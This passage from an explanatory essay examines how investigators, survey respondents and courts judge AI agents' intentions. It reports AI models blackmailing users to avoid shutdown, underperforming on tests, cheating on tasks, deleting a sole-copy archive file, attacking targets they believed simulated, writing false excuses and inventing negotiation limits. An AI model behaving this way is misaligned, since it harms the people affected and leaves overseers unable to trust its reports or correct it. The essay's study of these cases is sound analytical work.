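The omission from the report suggests concealment but does not prove it, because every report leaves things out, and the agent may have thought that its user cared only about the result. One could test this by giving the agent the same task with funds from a source that raised no ethical doubt. An agent that mentions a respectable source but omits a dubious one is probably hiding something. If it omits both, it may just write short reports. Either way, a user who saw only the final report would not learn about the doubt that the agent had written down a little earlier.

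### Failing on purpose or misunderstanding the user

A model's stated reasons can also be ambiguous when it underperforms. Researchers have disagreed about why OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 performed below their ability on a test. Some think the models did so on purpose, while others think they misunderstood what the user wanted. Both sides edited the test to see whether the behaviour would change.

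Such edits are useful only if they bear on one explanation and not the other, which is difficult to arrange. Suppose researchers add a sentence telling the model that the user wants its best effort. If it still underperforms, misunderstanding becomes a poor explanation. If it improves, that does not show that it had been confused, because a model that had been failing on purpose might also obey a direct order. If researchers instead remove whatever reason the test gave the model to do badly, improvement does not show that it had been failing on purpose, because a model that had taken that reason as a hint about the user's wishes would also improve.

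The two explanations can also both be true. A model might deliberately choose wrong answers because it thinks the user wants a low score. "I gave wrong answers on purpose" would then be an honest report, but the model would not have the intent to deceive that people usually fear when they hear that a model has failed deliberately. To establish a motive, investigators have to find out what purpose the model thought the low score would serve, which they cannot learn from a statement that the errors were intentional.

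AISI asked models whether they had cheated on their tasks. When they acknowledged an action that met AISI's definition of cheating, they often said it was allowed. AISI thinks they may sometimes have genuinely misunderstood what was allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview each called such an action acceptable in some answers and unacceptable in others. A model's admission of what it did can therefore be reliable even when its answers don't settle whether it thought it was breaking a rule.

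### When a stated belief does predict behaviour

Agents' statements can still be informative. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic and its collaborators put models into a fictional company where they could avoid being shut down by blackmailing a user. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test or real. It resorted to blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in about 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. Reading that statement alone could therefore have made the model's behaviour much easier to predict.

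The statement may not have caused the difference. The researchers did not choose which belief the model expressed, so something else may have influenced both the statement and the decision. For instance, if the model became absorbed in the story during a run, it might be more likely both to write "this is real" and to make a threat. To show that the belief itself mattered, researchers would have to insert the statement and let the model continue, as Anthropic later did with its research model.

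The effect is also the reverse of the one in the Claude intrusions, where models were more willing to attack when they wrote that their surroundings were simulated. Opus 4 was less willing to blackmail when it wrote that it was in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish the two beliefs. A model that thinks its target is simulated has a reason to believe that an attack will hurt nobody, while a model that thinks somebody is testing its alignment has a reason to behave well because it is being watched. "This isn't real" could express either belief, and an investigator who mistook one for the other would draw the wrong conclusion about what the agent was willing to do.

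## How people and courts judge machines by intention

Investigators can rerun an agent and search its transcript, but most people who judge one will hear only a short account of what it did. Researchers have studied how people react to such accounts by telling them stories in which either a person or a machine takes the same action.

### The same act by a person and a machine

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, ran dozens of these experiments with 5,904 people in the United States. The stories included car accidents, biased hiring decisions and risky choices that went wrong. Each participant read about either a human or a machine, and rated how harmful, intentional and wrong the action was. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and fitted a formula to them, separately for humans and machines:

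wrongness = a × harm + b × intention + c × (harm × intention)

The last term allows intention to matter more when the harm is greater. In one version of the model, the fitted numbers imply the following changes in wrongness:

| Change | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rises from none to extreme, with no intention | +0.18 | +0.35 |
| Harm rises from none to extreme, with full intention | +0.70 | +0.65 |
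| Intention rises from none to full, with extreme harm | +0.35 | +0.14 |

Hidalgo and his co-authors sum this up by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Intention still matters for machines, however. When the harm is extreme, it affects a machine's rating more than a third as much as a human's, so Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* overstates the case when it calls intent "irrelevant" to how people judge machines. The smaller effect does suggest that excuses help machines less. If an employee and an AI agent both caused extreme harm and convinced everyone that they hadn't meant to, the employee's rating would improve by 0.35 and the agent's by only 0.14.

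People also seem less willing to accept that a machine has had an accident. When a tree fell in front of a car, they attributed more intention to a self-driving car than to a human driver. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see such a crash as an error by the machine but as bad luck for the driver. In stories about biased hiring and admissions, by contrast, people thought that humans acted more intentionally than machines, and judged the humans more harshly.

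These figures are only a rough guide. The model assumes that perceived harm and intention don't depend on whether the actor was a machine, which the researchers call a "heroic assumption" because they know it is untrue. Some participants may also have rated an action as intentional because they already thought it was wrong. In a well-known 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and others, people blamed a human for diverting a runaway train towards one miner to save four, but blamed a robot for not diverting it. When Hidalgo's group repeated the experiment with 200 people, the difference was slight and not statistically significant.

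The difference in how people judge humans and machines may also shrink as machines become more capable. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes an experiment that varied how much people thought a machine could plan and act, and how much they thought it could feel. People judged a machine more as they would a human when they thought it was better able to plan and act, but not when they thought it could feel more. Current agents plan and act for hours, so people may judge them more by their intentions than the 2021 figures suggest.

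### What the machine knew

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, looked at knowledge instead of intention. They told 513 people about Jarvis, who looks after a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered, while in others a dry season left many people seriously ill.

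Knowledge mattered far more than anything else. It accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in ratings of wrongness and 22 per cent of the variation in blame, after setting aside the effects of the other factors. Whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in wrongness and 4 per cent in blame. People were as willing to say the robot knew about the pollution as to say the employee did. In case they meant this loosely, Stuart and Kneer let them choose more cautious wordings, such as "had information", but people did not prefer these for the robot any more than for the employee.

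This seems to conflict with the idea that people judge machines by outcomes. One possible explanation is that people care less about a machine's aim than about whether it knew what would happen. If so, the second half of the archive agent's sentence, "did not expect anyone to need the file", would affect people's verdict more than the first.

Oddly, people blamed the robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer think that once there are victims, people may look for a human who is really responsible. They warn that a robot that learned from such blame could come to prefer actions that harm people. However, the difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't. Only about 43 people read each of the 12 versions, so the effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies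 on it.

### Harmful and helpful side effects

In 2003 Joshua Knobe gave visitors to a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman who approves a profitable new programme. In the first, the chairman hears that the programme will also harm the environment, and replies that he doesn't care about that and only wants to make a profit. Of those who read this version, 82 per cent said that he harmed the environment intentionally. In the second, he hears that the programme will help the environment, and he doesn't care about that either. Only 23 per cent of those who read this version said that he helped the environment intentionally.

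The chairman reports the same indifference in both versions, and the story gives no reason to doubt him. People can therefore believe everything someone says about his aims and still judge whether a side effect was intentional partly by whether it was bad. An agent that says "I meant only to free space" could be telling the truth, and a reader could believe it but still say that it destroyed the customer's records on purpose.

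The fertiliser story is similar to Knobe's, but its side effect is never good, so it cannot show whether people judge machines the same way. A direct test would use two versions of the archive case. In both, the agent would write that it cared only about disk space. In one, it would know that the deletion would destroy the customer's records, and in the other, it would know that the deletion would remove a virus from the customer's system. If people called only the first effect intentional, reviewers who label agents' actions intentional might partly be recording their own disapproval.

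Surveys like these cannot establish which verdicts are correct. Hidalgo and his co-authors say their book is about how humans judge machines, not how they should. The tendency to judge machines by outcomes might be a prejudice or a sensible response to not knowing what a machine intends, and the ratings are consistent with either explanation. Stuart and Kneer argue that blaming machines could gain moral and legal significance if enough people did it, even if it were a mistake. That is a good reason to study the practice, but it doesn't show that the blame is correct.

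The fertiliser experiment also didn't test the hardest part of judging a real agent, which is deciding whether to believe it. Participants were simply told what Jarvis knew. Researchers could study this decision by showing people an agent's excuse together with evidence for or against it, such as a record that the agent had opened the "sole copy" note.

### How courts weigh a defendant's word

The *Model Penal Code* grades mental states as purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. The grade can determine how serious a crime is, so the same death might be murder, manslaughter or no crime at all. Civil courts often draw these lines differently. In American tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, someone who is substantially certain that his act will cause a harm counts as intending it.

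Under the penal code, a person also knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes that it is not. This exception would matter for a human intruder who reasoned as Mythos 5 did. If he saw strong signs that his target was real but sincerely believed it was simulated, he would not know under the code that it was real, though a prosecutor might still show that he was reckless.

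Courts usually have to infer such states of mind. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites *Morissette v. United States*, a 1952 Supreme Court case. Joseph Morissette had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge would not let the jury consider that defence. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury should have decided what he intended. It said jurors might have believed him because he took the casings openly and readily admitted it.

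Morissette's word mattered because his conduct supported it. Jurors may believe a defendant without such support, and sometimes an innocent person has only his word. But jurors do not have to accept it, because a guilty person would probably say the same thing. An admission is usually stronger evidence, since people seldom invent facts that could send them to prison.

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in American federal courts, reflect some of these concerns. Prosecutors can use a defendant's earlier statements against him, but he generally cannot use them himself to prove that what he said was true. He can instead testify and face cross-examination. An exception covers statements about a person's state of mind at the time of speaking, such as a plan, but normally not statements about what he remembers having believed. "I'm going to free some space" could therefore be admissible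 when "I was only trying to free space" is not. When the company investigates its agent, it should likewise give a plan more weight than a later explanation.

These rules concern statements by people. Courts have generally admitted machine output if someone can show that the machine is reliable, but that approach suits a thermometer better than an agent explaining its motives, because an otherwise reliable agent might still give a false excuse.

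Conduct after the event can also be evidence of intent. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) gives the example of a defendant whose intimidation of a witness can show that he knew he was guilty. By the same reasoning, Mythos 5's false excuse on GitHub suggests that it knew it had done something wrong. The inference is weaker for an AI agent, since Mythos 5 might have written the excuse only because it helped with the task.

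In contract law, a person's private intention may not matter even if he can prove it. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. Gervais and Nay argue that this is typical: legal intent is more a tool for allocating responsibility than a description of someone's mind. Their account fits contract law well but criminal law less well, because the jury in Morissette's case needed to know what he actually believed, even though it could only infer it.

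### When the program cannot testify

Courts have long dealt with nonhuman legal persons. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have always acted through human officeholders, whom courts can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human responsible for it.

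Bathaee argues that many laws that require proof of intent could become unenforceable when nobody can explain an AI system's actions. He describes a trading program that learns from market data and has access to a Twitter account. The program places and withdraws orders, reposts news articles, some of them false, and profits when a share price crashes. Its designer cannot tell whether the reposts are part of its strategy. Investors who sue for market manipulation have to prove intent to deceive, but the designer did not plan the deception and the program cannot provide an explanation for its actions.

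He contrasts this with the prosecution of Michael Coscia, who used a trading program to move prices by placing large orders he intended to cancel. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for a program to act "like a decoy". The court could convict Coscia because a witness knew what he had asked the program to do. If Coscia had asked only for profit and the program had worked out the trick by itself, no witness could have given such testimony.

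Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. When a program only advises a person, courts should apply the usual tests of intent to that person. When the program acts by itself, liability should depend on how transparent it is, what limits its makers and users placed on it, and how carefully they monitored it. He rejects strict liability, under which people are liable for a harm however careful they were, because people cannot take precautions against results they cannot foresee. But a company that cannot predict what its agent will delete can still make backups, restrict the agent's permissions, or give the job to a person.

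Bathaee wrote before language-model agents, which explain themselves, often at length. A lawyer could cross-examine one, but its answers would depend heavily on how the questions were worded. Bathaee also distinguishes programs that nobody can analyse from those that investigators can probe to learn roughly what influences their decisions. Agents seem to belong to the second group, since investigators of this year's intrusions could change the evidence and observe what the models did. Courts may therefore have more information than he feared, but most of it will come from experiments rather than the agent's testimony.

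### Standards that do not require an intention

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that courts stop asking what an AI program intended. They think current AI systems do not have intentions in the way humans do, so laws that require intention might let the people who use these systems escape liability. They suggest that courts could instead presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts could also ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program took reasonable care.

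Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one example. An American public figure who sues for it has to show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a language model falsely claims that a senator committed a list of crimes, Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with malice. They think a court should ask whether its designers were reasonably careful in choosing training data, filtering the output and testing the model. If a user deliberately prompted the model to produce the false list and then published it, the court could still ask what the user intended.

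Their best argument does not depend on whether AI systems have intentions. The main reason to consider what a human speaker knew is to protect his freedom to speak, because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes will say less. A program has no such freedom to protect. Even if Dennett is right that agents have beliefs and aims, that alone would not give an agent a right to have a court consider them.

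A critic could reply that developers can be frightened into caution even if programs cannot, and that they might withdraw useful products. That is a real concern when deciding how strict the standard for developers should be, but it does not give courts a reason to ask what the program intended.

Gervais and Nay reach a similar conclusion by testing whether agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intention in people. In 50 trials, an agent had to set up a web server despite repeated software errors. It often changed its methods but never substituted an easier goal, even when it gave up. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents made up budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

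Gervais and Nay argue that companies which know that agents persist and deceive may be reckless if they deploy them in risky settings without safeguards. They do not conclude that anyone should prosecute the agents. Their claim about companies is plausible, but the experiments are weak evidence because an AI system, Claude Code, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated them with little human guidance. Persistence also shows only what an agent is pursuing, not what harm it expects to cause.

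### Scoring functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system behaves as if it had intentions, without asking whether it is conscious. Evaluators would score it from 0 to 4 on five features: purpose, foresight, volition (starting tasks without being told to), commitment over time, and coherence. The average determines a level from 0 to 4, and systems at higher levels would need closer supervision. For example, a program that drafts contracts and revises them without instructions might average 3.0, which is level 3, and a lawyer might then have to approve its most important clauses.

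The measure could help a company decide how much freedom to give an agent. It is much less useful for judging what an agent has done, because it describes the agent's general tendencies and not what it foresaw on one occasion. The average can also hide differences in foresight, which would be most relevant to a court judging the deletion of the archive. An agent that scores 4 for purpose, commitment and coherence, 3 for volition and 0 for foresight has an average of 3.0. An agent with the foresight and coherence scores swapped has the same average.

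Self-reports could also affect the result, because coherence includes whether a system's explanations fit its actions. An agent that had learned to explain its actions consistently might score higher. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that systems could game the test and that nobody has yet validated it.

### What the makers and users foresaw

A court can decide an ordinary negligence case without the agent's own account because the standard is objective. If the company's customer sues over the archive, the court can ask whether a reasonable company would have kept a second copy or made its agent check for one. The answer is the same whether the agent was hiding a log, had ignored the note or had never opened it. If the customer had mislabelled the file and no reasonable precaution would have revealed the mistake, the company would not be negligent. The court also does not need to know what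 the company actually foresaw, because the test is what it should have foreseen.

But the parties can still argue about how to describe the risk. The company could not have predicted that its agent would delete this particular file for this particular reason, but it could easily have predicted that an agent with permission to delete files would sooner or later delete one that somebody needed. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, expects developers to argue that a harm was unforeseeable because it came about in a new or obscure way, and rejects that argument. This seems right where the general kind of harm was predictable. Huberman raises the harder problem that a learning machine may cause harm that can't be traced to any wrongful act by its designers, manufacturers or users. An objective standard may then leave the victim without compensation unless the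 law imposes strict liability.

Some penalties still depend on what someone actually knew. To show that the company was reckless, a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody there was aware of the risk. The evidence would again include self-reports, such as a manager's claim that nobody had expected the agent to behave like that. But lawyers can cross-examine the manager and compare her testimony with her emails and the company's actions. And now that Anthropic and AISI have published their findings, a developer that gives a similar agent unrestricted internet access can hardly say that nobody could have foreseen an attack on outsiders.

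The agent's own words can matter here whether or not they are true. Suppose the archive agent had written "this may be the only copy" in its chain of thought ten times before and deleted the file each time. Those sentences might not describe anything that influenced the agent. But if an employee had read them, the company would have known that its agent might be destroying records and would have had reason to investigate.

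This could tempt companies not to read what their agents write. But courts can already treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it, a doctrine known as wilful blindness. Gervais and Nay suggest applying it to companies that refuse to test how their systems behave under stress. It could also apply to a company that stopped monitoring its agents' transcripts for fear of what it would find. A company that was too disorganised to read them would not be wilfully blind, but it would probably be negligent.
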